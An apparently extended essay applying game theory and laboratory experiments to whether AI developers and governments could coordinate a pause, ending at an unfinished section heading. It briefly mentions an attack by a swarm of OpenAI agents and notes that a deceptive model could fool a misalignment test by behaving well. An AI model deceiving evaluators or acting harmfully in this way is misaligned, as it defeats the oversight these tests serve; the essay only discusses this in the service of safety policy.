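Parties can disagree about a pause even if they care about the same things. Suppose two governments both think that a year's pause would do 1 unit of harm, through delayed medicines and lost income, and that a disaster would do 100. The expected benefit of the pause is 100 × p × s, where p is the chance of disaster without it and s is the share of that risk that a year of research would remove.

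| Chance of disaster without a pause | Benefit if a year removes half the risk | Benefit if a year removes a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 percent | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The pause is worthwhile in only one of the four cases. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, according to The Korea Times. A government that accepted this estimate would still refuse the pause if it expected the research to achieve little. A government that put the risk at 1 percent would refuse even if it thought the research would achieve a lot. Inspections would not change either decision, because neither comes from selfishness or distrust. But a government that favours the pause may take a refusal as proof that its rival wants to win the race.

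New evidence doesn't necessarily make the estimates converge. Amodei saw the attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents as a warning of catastrophe. According to Breakthrough Journal, there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though such software can do terrible damage.

Governments that disagree about the risk could still agree on what would change their minds. They might promise to pause only if a model passed a certain test. A sceptical government would expect to give up little, because it would think a model unlikely to pass soon, and a worried one would get a commitment it could not otherwise obtain. They could write such a test for hacking today, but for misalignment they would first need one that a deceptive model couldn't fool by behaving well. The sceptical government might also find that it had promised more than it expected. If the trigger had been a model beating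 Zero Energy, which AISI expected to remain unbeaten through 2026, the pause would already be due.

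## Does talking help parties cooperate?

Two governments that agree on a trigger for a pause still have to believe each other's promises to respect it. Most of what governments and companies tell one another about their plans for AI is cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. A chief executive who promises to slow down if competitors do gives up nothing by promising, and no court will enforce the promise. Economists have worked out when a listener should believe such promises, and have tested their answers in experiments with students playing for money.

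### When a promise is believable

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who knows how able she is and an employer who doesn't. The employer has a hard job and an easy job to fill. If the applicant would be happy only in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. If the hard job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim to be able whether she is or not, and the employer learns nothing. So talk alone can change what people do, as long as the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing.

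Economists apply two tests to a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if only a speaker who intends to keep it would want the listener to believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint isn't self-committing, because a party does better by racing even if its rival believes the promise. The rival knows this and ignores the promise, so talk should not change what either party does.

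In a stag hunt, the promise of restraint is self-committing, because each party does best by showing restraint if the other does. But the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the promise may not be self-signalling. The middle row of the table gives the payoffs in his example.

| Game | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Does a party keep a promise that its rival believes? | Does a party that plans to race gain by lying? |
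|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 9 | 8 | 0 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Stag hunt with a safe option | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Yes | No |

In Aumann's game, a party that plans to race gets 8 if its rival holds back and 7 if the rival also races. A party wants its rival to hold back whether or not it plans to race itself, so it will promise restraint in both cases, and the rival learns nothing from the promise. In the game in the last row, a party that races gets 8 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by falsely promising restraint.

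Aumann's objection therefore applies whenever a developer gets a higher payoff from racing alone than from racing against others. This was true of the AI stag hunt discussed earlier, where the payoffs were 4.8 and 2.5. It is probably true of any realistic AI race, since a developer that plans to race would nearly always prefer its competitors not to.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) recounts Joseph Farrell's reply that Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker has already decided what to do, but much less clear if the speaker talks first and decides afterwards. In the second case, a party that expects its rival to believe its promise of restraint does best to keep it.

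*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) showed that talk brings only partial coordination when the parties favour different agreements. If East and West, the two governments that each preferred their own safety tests, choose without talking, then in the equilibrium that treats them alike, each insists on its own tests 75 percent of the time, and they end up with common tests 37.5 percent of the time. If they first announce their choices simultaneously, follow the announcements if they match, and otherwise choose as before, the chance of common tests rises to about 49 percent. More rounds of announcements would never raise it above 50 percent, because the prospect of another round gives each side more reason to insist on its own tests. If only one government could speak, it would name its own tests and the other would go along, but then they would quarrel over who speaks.

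### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Without talk, groups often miss the outcome that all their members prefer. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil studied a stag hunt for many players, in which each player chose how much effort to make and everyone's payoff depended partly on the lowest effort in the group. According to Charness, small groups with fixed members reached the best outcome and large ones did not. Arithmetic explains part of the difference, since a player who is 95 percent sure of each partner can be only 46 percent sure that 15 partners will all do their part. Blume and Ortmann (2007) reported that brief, costless messages helped groups reach better outcomes in games of this type.

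Russell Cooper and colleagues tested communication between two players in 1992, using a game like the one in the last row of the table. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs never reached the best outcome without messages. They reached it 53 percent of the time when one player could announce a choice, and 90 percent when both could.

In that game, players had nothing to gain by lying. Charness also cites an experiment with payoffs like Aumann's, in which both players sent messages. As Aumann would have expected, when both players had announced the cooperative choice, they made it only 50 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent in a repeat of Cooper's game.

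In Charness's own experiment, by contrast, messages increased cooperation. In Barcelona, 252 people, nearly all students, played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. To send a message, one player in each pair marked their intended choice on a form before both players chose. In the version that used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, both players made the cooperative choice in 86 percent of rounds with messages and 17 percent without.

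Charness then tried the payoffs from the experiment that had supported Aumann, and both players cooperated 84 percent of the time, so the payoffs can't explain the different results. Perhaps one clear message is easier to trust than two that cross, or people feel more bound by a message they write by hand than by one they send on a computer. The students in the two experiments may also have differed.

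Farrell's point about order held up fairly well in another version of the game. Pairs reached the best outcome 88 percent of the time when the sender wrote the message before choosing, 38 percent when everyone knew the sender had already chosen, and 13 percent without messages. The six groups behind the 38 percent average varied widely, with two cooperating almost always and two almost never. An AI developer that promises restraint when everyone suspects it has already started its next big training run can expect a similarly mixed reception, so it would do better to make the promise before committing chips to the run.

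### Promises that people could profitably break

Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same forms. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time but kept the promise only about one time in ten. Their partners mostly ignored these promises, and both players cooperated in 2 percent of rounds, close to what theory predicts.

Talk has helped more in other experiments. Meta-analyses by David Sally (1995) and Daniel Balliet (2010), which combine the results of many studies, found that talk raises cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games by more than theory predicts. In a short review published with *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that talk is much less reliable in such games than in coordination games. How people talk seems to matter a good deal. Talk works best face to face in small groups, where members can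 do what a tick on an anonymous form doesn't allow: discuss the problem and extract promises that they feel morally bound to keep.

If people dislike breaking their word, their actual payoffs differ from those in the table. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a party gains 2.2 by betraying a trusting rival. Someone whose guilt would outweigh that gain prefers to keep the promise. If that person feels no guilt about racing against a rival that also cheats, the game becomes a stag hunt. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests.

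Personal honour is a weak basis for a treaty. A president who makes a promise at a summit may feel bound by it, but the next president may not. A chief executive who feels guilty about breaking a promise to a competitor also answers to shareholders. Personal honour probably helps most with short-term commitments that the same few people make and carry out.

### Games in which everyone loses together

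The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulated AI race endangered only themselves. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduces a game in which the danger is shared. Each of six players starts with €40 and can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they will probably lose it all. The players could not talk. When the risk of loss was high, half of the groups reached the target and the rest narrowly missed it.

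Groups generally failed when the risk was lower, which was reasonable. If missing the target brings a 50 percent chance of losing everything, a player in a group that pays nothing can expect to keep €20, the same amount a player keeps after paying a fair share of €20.

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added talk and inequality. They put 240 German students into groups of six, with a 50 percent risk of losing their remaining money if the group missed the target, and had a computer make the first three rounds of payments. In some groups it took €2 a round from everyone, so each player still gained a little from reaching the target. In others it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. If everyone then paid €2 a round, the rich players would end with €26 instead of an expected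 €20 if nobody paid, but the poor players could expect €14 either way, so they had no reason to contribute unless the rich paid more.

Half of the groups could make non-binding pledges before rounds 4 and 8. The table shows the number of groups that reached the target.

| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

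Tavoni and colleagues call the effect of pledges dramatic, but there were few groups. If pledges made no difference, a gap at least as large as 13 successes to 7, in either direction, would still occur by chance about 11 percent of the time. The evidence that people meant their pledges is more convincing. For the last three rounds, groups pledged about €31 on average and paid about €31. Groups whose members kept close to their pledges were also more likely to succeed.

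In the unequal groups that later reached the target, the rich players paid an average of €3.17 in round 4, compared with €2.06 in those that failed. This doesn't prove that the early payments caused the success, because generous players may have landed in the same groups. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor players and 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more. Countries that trail in AI might make a similar demand of the leader, which would have more to protect by averting a disaster.

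*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a 2020 experiment with groups of 3, 7 and 11, found that even minimal communication could overcome a group's inaction.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, 400 students faced a harder task in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost about €15, and cheap chips alone were never enough. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, and everyone saw all the proposals and pledges. The instructions didn't mention the climate, so opinions about it can't have affected the results.

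When the players knew that the group needed 150 chips to avoid the disaster, eight of the ten groups succeeded. In each of the two that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of the ten groups made disaster certain, and the other reduced its probability only to 93 percent. These players had talked just as much as players who knew the threshold and pledged slightly more, an average of 15.8 chips instead of 14.7, but they bought about half as many. Only 18 percent kept their pledges, compared with 98 percent when the threshold was known.

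### Why an uncertain threshold turns coordination into a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135. A player who buys the missing 15 spends €6 and gets back €0.75 from the chips, a net cost of €5.25, and avoids losing €15. Buying one chip fewer would save less than €1 and bring on the disaster. Each player wants to contribute if the others do, as in a stag hunt.

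If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Each chip also pays every player €0.05, so the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1. All ten players together get €2, so the group would gain if everyone kept buying, but each player does better by leaving it to the others. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so promises to contribute are no longer self-committing.

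Players' incentives change when the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide, because at that width an expensive chip just earns back its €1 price (€15/15.8 + €0.05). Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared groups facing narrower and wider ranges than this. Their figures for the widest range and the known threshold match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups.

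| Where the threshold may lie | What one €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups sure of avoiding disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18 percent |

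Players in these experiments contributed only once. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used a version of Milinski's ten-round game, so players could see whether others were keeping their pledges. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42 percent chance, compared with almost no chance in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. Part of the improvement comes from the rules, because the threshold could be low enough for even small contributions to meet it. But uncertainty also cut contributions by only 15 percent, from $119 to about $101, compared with half in the one-shot game.

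Hurlstone and colleagues gave some groups a warning halfway through. Learning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 did not help, but a narrower range of $108 to $132 raised the chance of avoiding disaster to 61 percent. With ten groups in each condition, this improvement was not statistically significant. A group given the narrower range could have made itself completely safe by paying $132, or $22 per player, but only two of these ten groups paid that much. Most aimed for about $120, which left an even chance of disaster.

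The same reasoning applies to a race, with some changes. Suppose two AI developers are level, and each is deciding whether to take one more step. Stepping ahead alone is worth 4, a disaster means a loss of 100, and the disaster happens when either developer reaches a certain step. If both know that the next step triggers the disaster, neither will take it. If the trigger is equally likely to be any of the next 100 steps, stepping ahead alone brings a gain of 4 and an expected loss of 1, so both advance. Each safe step makes the next one more dangerous, because fewer possible triggers remain. Developers who look only one step ahead, and fear no retaliation, would be willing to stop only when 25 possible steps were left. Measured from the start, there is a 75 percent chance that the disaster happens before then.

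Fudenberg and Koh's firms avoid this trap because they know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers don't know this and can't even agree on the range. Early evidence of danger could help them, but the experiments suggest it would have to be quite precise. A vague warning that disaster is possible is still better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues report that groups in Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced only gradual harm.

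Governments could set their own limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in a training run. Everyone would know where the limit was, but exceeding it slightly would usually do no harm. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that nature itself enforces an agreement to avoid a known threshold if avoiding it is valuable enough. Governments would have to enforce their own limit with penalties, such as the trade restrictions that Barrett and Dannenberg recommend for climate treaties.

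### From students to states

These experiments isolate the effect of a single change well. In Barcelona, the same kind of form raised mutual cooperation from 16 to 86 percent across all the stag hunts and left it at 2 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. But the experimenters set the payoffs and explained them to everyone, so experiments with students can't settle what the payoffs are for AI, which is much of what people disagree about.

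The laboratory also removes the obstacles described in earlier sections. Every player could afford to contribute, knew what counted as a contribution, and eventually saw exactly what the others had paid. The students' success under these conditions is weak evidence that governments would cooperate when they can't inspect one another's data centres. The students' failures are more worrying, because groups facing a wide range of thresholds failed even without those obstacles. On the other hand, governments can punish one another and interact for decades, and Hurlstone and colleagues' results suggest that even ten rounds make some difference.

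The stakes may also affect whether parties cooperate. A student who gambles on the threshold risks about €15, and might be more careful if a country were at risk. But the student might also be more tempted to gamble if the prize were lasting military superiority instead of the price of a few expensive chips.

Unlike students, who mostly play for themselves, negotiators have to please the people who sent them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected representatives to play the catastrophe game for them and could vote them out afterwards. They tended to elect selfish representatives, who contributed little and left fairer players to make up the difference. The groups could still avert disaster, but only because someone else gave in. Two uncompromising governments that each expect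 the other to give in would be more likely to fail.

Talk in laboratory experiments is also unusually public. All ten of Barrett and Dannenberg's players saw the same list of pledges and knew that the others saw it too. A private line such as the US-China incident channel reassures only the two governments that use it. Other governments have to infer what was promised from speeches, leaks and intelligence reports, without knowing how much their rivals have learned.

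## Why does it matter that everyone knows that everyone knows?

Imagine two AI companies, Alder and Birch, in the stag hunt described earlier, where each would stop training larger models if it were at least 87 percent sure that the other would stop too. Tests at both companies show that the next models would be very dangerous, but neither knows what the other has found, so each has *private knowledge* of the danger. Neither has reason to expect the other to stop, so both race.

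An evaluator who has seen both sets of results then tells Alder about Birch's and, in a separate meeting, tells Birch about Alder's. The danger is now *shared knowledge*, because each company knows that the other knows, but both still race. As far as Alder can tell, Birch thinks Alder has noticed nothing. Alder therefore expects Birch to predict that Alder will race, and to race in response, so Alder races. Birch reasons the same way about Alder.

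If the evaluator instead tells both companies in the same room, each sees the other hear the news. Alder knows that Birch knows, knows that Birch knows that Alder knows, and so on without end. This is *common knowledge*, and it is the first of the three situations in which both companies could sensibly stop. Neither company has to reason through each of these steps, because witnessing one event together is enough to create common knowledge.

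Most people seem to grasp the difference without being taught it. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker asked participants to play a butcher or a baker. Each could work alone for a sure profit or try to make hot dogs with the other, which paid more but only if both chose it. When participants knew only that hot dogs would pay well that day, about 15 percent tried to work together. About half did when a messenger told them that their partner had heard too, and about 85 percent did when a loudspeaker had announced it to everyone. An extra level of "she knows that you know" made little difference, so people apparently consider whether the information is public rather than count levels.

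### Two generals and a hundred e-mails

Computer scientists met the same problem in the 1970s, when they wanted to coordinate distant machines over unreliable lines. In the version Jim Gray popularised in 1978, two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, and whoever attacks alone is destroyed. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes to attack at dawn but won't attack without a reply, and the second replies but won't attack without knowing that the reply arrived.

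No number of messengers can make a joint attack certain. If any plan worked, there would be a working plan that used the fewest messages. Under that plan, the general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack whether or not he receives it, or the first could end up attacking alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest messages possible.

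These generals insist on certainty. Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that players willing to run some risk can also fail to coordinate. In a version of his game with Alder and Birch, only Alder can detect the danger, which is present half the time. If there is no danger, both companies do best to race. If Alder finds danger, its computer automatically sends a warning to Birch's, which sends back a confirmation. The computers then keep confirming each other's messages. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is. Each company then sees how many messages its own computer sent and decides whether to race.

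1. If Alder finds no danger, it races. If Birch hears nothing, it can be 99 percent sure that there was no warning to hear, so it races too.
2. If Alder finds danger but gets no confirmation, the network has lost either the warning (a chance of 1 percent) or Birch's reply (0.99 percent). The lost warning is slightly more likely, and in that case Birch has heard nothing and races. Alder can be at most 49.7 percent sure that Birch will hold back. It needs 87 percent, so it races.
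3. If Birch gets the warning and replies but hears no more, the network has lost either Birch's reply or Alder's answer to it. If it lost the reply, Alder is still waiting for a confirmation and races. Birch is therefore no more confident than Alder was, and races.
4. The same argument applies to a company that has sent three messages, or three hundred.

Both companies still race, even though they exchange a hundred messages on average. A more reliable network doesn't help, because even if it lost only one message in a million, the two explanations for a silence would still be about equally likely.

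Rubinstein found it hard to believe that a player who saw the number 17 on the screen would act as the theorem requires. Real people do better partly because few reason more than two or three steps ahead. A company on its fiftieth message has to race only if it expects its rival to follow the whole chain of reasoning, starting from the company that received no message. If it expects the rival to treat a few confirmations as enough, it should do the same.

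People can also choose a better channel. Suppose a regulator announces the danger on television, and each company has a 10 percent chance of missing the broadcast. A company that hears it can be 90 percent sure that the other did too. That is above the 87 percent it needs, so both can hold back if they hear the news. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, 1989) gives the general rule that near-certainty is enough, as long as anyone who learns the fact is also confident that the others have learned it. One broadcast that fails one time in ten is therefore more useful than a long chain of confirmations that fail one time in a hundred. Two governments trying to agree on a pause would do better to announce it side by side than to exchange any number of notes about it.

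### When each side measures the danger for itself

In the e-mail game, players can fail to coordinate because messages may get lost. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) that small differences in what the players observe can have much the same effect. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (1998) used this idea to explain when speculators attack a currency. It is relevant to AI because each developer estimates the danger from its own tests, so their estimates can differ.

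In the earlier stag hunt, q was the chance of disaster if one company races and p the chance if both do. Let p always be 10 percentage points higher than q. If Alder and Birch both know q exactly, both race when q is below 0.375 and both hold back when q is above about 0.83. Between those values, either outcome is stable.

Now suppose that each company's estimate of q may be off by up to 0.01 either way, with every error equally likely. Alder's estimate is 0.38, so restraint is worthwhile only if Alder is at least 97 percent sure that Birch will hold back. But there is a 28 percent chance that Birch's estimate is below 0.375, in which case Birch races whatever it expects Alder to do. So Alder races. A company with an estimate of 0.39 now has to allow for a rival that races at 0.38. It can be at most 88 percent sure that its rival will hold back and needs to be 92 percent sure, so it races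 too. The same reasoning applies to higher and higher estimates, in smaller and smaller steps, up to 0.5. It stops there because a company with an estimate of 0.5 thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it, and at that level of danger even odds are enough to justify restraint.

| Chance of disaster if one company races | Both know it exactly | Each has a slightly different estimate |
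|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | Both race | Both race |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | Either outcome is stable | Both race |
| 0.5 to 0.83 | Either outcome is stable | Both hold back |
| Above 0.83 | Both hold back | Both hold back |

In the second row, both companies know that the danger is high enough that a truce would benefit both, and their estimates differ only slightly. They still race, because racing is safer for a company that may have misjudged its rival, even though it puts everyone at risk.

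Publishing a joint evaluation to both companies would make a truce possible in the second row. But in the third row, where private estimates guarantee restraint, a public figure would let the companies scare each other into a race. This contrast is much weaker in laboratory experiments than in theory. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) found in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* that players used cutoffs whether their information was public or private, and were only somewhat more willing to take the risky joint action when it was public.

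### Conventions, landmarks and ceremonies

The philosopher David Lewis gave one of the first careful accounts of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). A convention, such as driving on the left, is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it. It persists because these expectations are common knowledge, so most drivers keep left without police having to make them. An AI safety convention could work the same way in a stag hunt, but something would first have to establish those expectations.

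Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) suggests how people can coordinate without communicating. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't talk beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such answers focal points. Their only special merit is that each person expects the other to think of them. By this reasoning, a complete stop to training has an advantage over a 60-day waiting period, because "none" stands out, whereas anyone who can argue for 60 days can also argue for 55. Parties that want a number could pick one they all already know, such as the 10^26 computing operations that a 2023 American executive order used to decide which models developers had to report.

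The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that many ceremonies that look like empty display exist to produce common knowledge. A coronation tells few people anything new, but everyone in the crowd can see that others are watching too. Chwe explains Super Bowl advertising in a similar way. Apple launched the Macintosh there in 1984, when buyers had reason to care whether others would buy one too. On this account, a signing ceremony can matter even if the agreement's text contains nothing new.

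### What the July 2026 statement made public

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this isn't guaranteed. The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and nobody can say exactly how much that would speed up AI development. The signers see a real risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

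*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day. The number passed 1,200 the next day and later reached 1,386. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the first day has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a rough count, based on LinkedIn, showing that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. He noted that xAI was conspicuously absent. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

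John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because "this statement helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted the companies to start designing those mechanisms without waiting for the government. His point about common knowledge fits the theory well. An engineer at OpenAI who worried about automated research may have suspected that people at Google did too. After July, she and the signatories at Google could see each other's names on the statement.

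But the signers made it common knowledge only that many insiders want the tools for slowing down to exist. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". The signers' own comments vary a good deal, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panic. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't sprawl.

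A text can also be common knowledge even when its meaning is not. People who heard about the statement got different accounts of what it said. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) wrongly reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development.

The mildness attracted signatures but made each one less informative. *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* is by a critic who once favoured building such a "pause button" but came to think its main appeal was that nobody could object to it. Suppose Birch sees a 50 percent chance that Alder's chief scientist would support matching a rival's restraint. If 90 percent of the willing and 60 percent of the unwilling would sign a mild statement, his signature raises Birch's estimate to 60 percent. If he instead signed a tougher pledge that 60 percent of the willing and 5 percent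 of the unwilling would sign, the estimate would rise to 92 percent.

### "I think so"

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, came closer to such a pledge at Davos in January 2026. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined in, he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. He added that it would be no use for one company, one nation or even the whole West to stop alone. At the same meeting, Amodei said he would prefer a slower pace but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

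Transformer called this a prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally be a stag hunt. It is a stag hunt if each company would stop racing once it was sure that its rivals had stopped. Hassabis answered nearly this question about DeepMind. If he meant what he said about advocating a pause, and would also have carried one out, DeepMind under his leadership had no incentive to race during a universal pause.

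The journalist Robert Wright, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), remarked that Hassabis's conditional promise was pretty easy to make, because no one expects all the other players to be willing soon. Any conditional promise is easy to make when its condition seems unlikely to be met. Hassabis's promise would mean more if his rivals made it too, since each promise would make the others' conditions more likely to be met. The promise was also personal. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August, according to The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, and his successor hasn't inherited the promise.

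After an open letter called for a six-month moratorium in spring 2023, campaigners asked OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to publish their positions, including any conditions, such as being willing to pause if a named rival agreed to something in return. Scott Alexander has since asked Amodei whether a pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. This is a good question because Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and universal participation would remove most of the first objection but perhaps none of the second.

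In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander complains that people who propose a mutual pause end up arguing against a unilateral one that hardly anybody wants. He quotes the campaigner David Krueger, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. If opponents hear "we will stop if you do" as "we will stop", each side's conditional offer can be public without becoming common knowledge.

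Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that conditional promises are as easy as they look. A company that promises to stop when its rivals do must eventually decide whether they have stopped, based on ambiguous evidence that companies don't usually act on. He would rather see one company stop first, using its own definition of stopping, move its researchers to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. This is close to what the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a 17 percent chance of being followed was enough. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026, though endorsing a slower pace is not a public stop.

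### A pledge that waits for others

Employees could make conditional promises too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes that researchers pledge to spend at least K months away from work that advances AI models if at least N employees of each frontier company sign the pledge. They might take leave, strike, or come to work but only work on safety. The provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would check that signers work where they say they do and keep their names secret until the condition is met. Until then, it would publish only each company's total, without naming the company. Signers could revoke their pledge if their circumstances changed.

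This design keeps each signature secret until enough people have signed, so a researcher who signs early isn't exposed. The site then publishes every name at once, and the signers all learn together who is supposed to walk out.

A researcher might gladly join a walkout of at least 100 people at each company, but think a smaller one would achieve nothing and get her fired. If all signers keep their word, she can safely sign a pledge with N set at 100 or more, whatever she believes about her colleagues. The pledge is attractive because without it she would have to be confident that 99 others would walk out when she did.

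If only 80 percent of signers keep their word, 100 signatures produce about 80 strikers. Raising N to 125 gives an average of 100, but turnout at any one company would still fall short almost half the time. To be 95 percent sure of at least 100 strikers at all seven companies, N has to be about 140. This assumes that each signer decides independently. If one company threatened to dismiss everyone who walked out, most of its signers might back out together, and no reasonable increase in N would make up for that.

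The other danger is a leak. If there is a 2 percent chance that a signer's employer finds out, and that would cost her a year's pay, then signing costs her about a week's pay on average even if the pledge never takes effect. Some signers would risk much more. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa who loses her job has 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China may face consequences beyond dismissal. According to the proposal itself, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work e-mail address.

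So a pledge can be safe to sign and still fail. Once enough colleagues have signed, one more researcher gains little by adding her name and avoids K months of trouble by not signing. The requirement that every company reach N also lets the staff of any one company block the pledge. If each of the seven had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would reach it is only 21 percent. Leaving out the Chinese companies would raise the odds, but American researchers might then refuse to stop while their Chinese rivals carried on.

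Companies could sign similar pledges. For example, a company could promise that, once four named rivals had made the same promise, it would wait 60 days before using a new model for research. Free riding would be less tempting with so few signers, but each would still need to see what the others were doing, and Irving's ambiguous evidence would make it hard to tell whether the condition had been met.

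### When publicity fails or does harm

Common knowledge helps parties that want the same outcome but doubt each other. If Alder and Birch were in a prisoner's dilemma, they would still race even if the danger were common knowledge. Some uncertainty about each other may even help them cooperate. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that two players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times can cooperate for most of the rounds if each thinks there is a small chance that the other always returns cooperation. If it were common knowledge that both were rational and self-interested, they would defect from the first round.

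Publicity can also spread discouraging news. If a government announces that it intends to dominate AI, each of its rivals hears the announcement and knows that the others heard it. Any rival that had hoped for restraint now has to expect the others to give up hope too. Similarly, if a conditional pledge had a public tally of only eleven names, every worried researcher would see that hardly anyone else was prepared to act.

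Public statements also have several audiences. The Tribune suspects that Amodei's proposals may be an effort to head off government regulation as public pressure grows. A rival can't easily tell whether a chief executive wants an agreement with competitors or lighter regulation, because the speech would be the same in either case. The rival could learn more from actions that put the executive's own company at a disadvantage, such as delaying a release.

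Private talks are sometimes better because they let a leader explore a concession without being held to it. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, on condition that the Soviet Union keep the promise secret. He feared that a public trade would look weak to allies and voters. An American president might likewise ask Beijing in private what it would want in return for a pause, when asking at a press conference would cause an uproar. But if a pause needs the cooperation of companies as well as governments, at least part of the bargain has to become public eventually.

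### What surveys add

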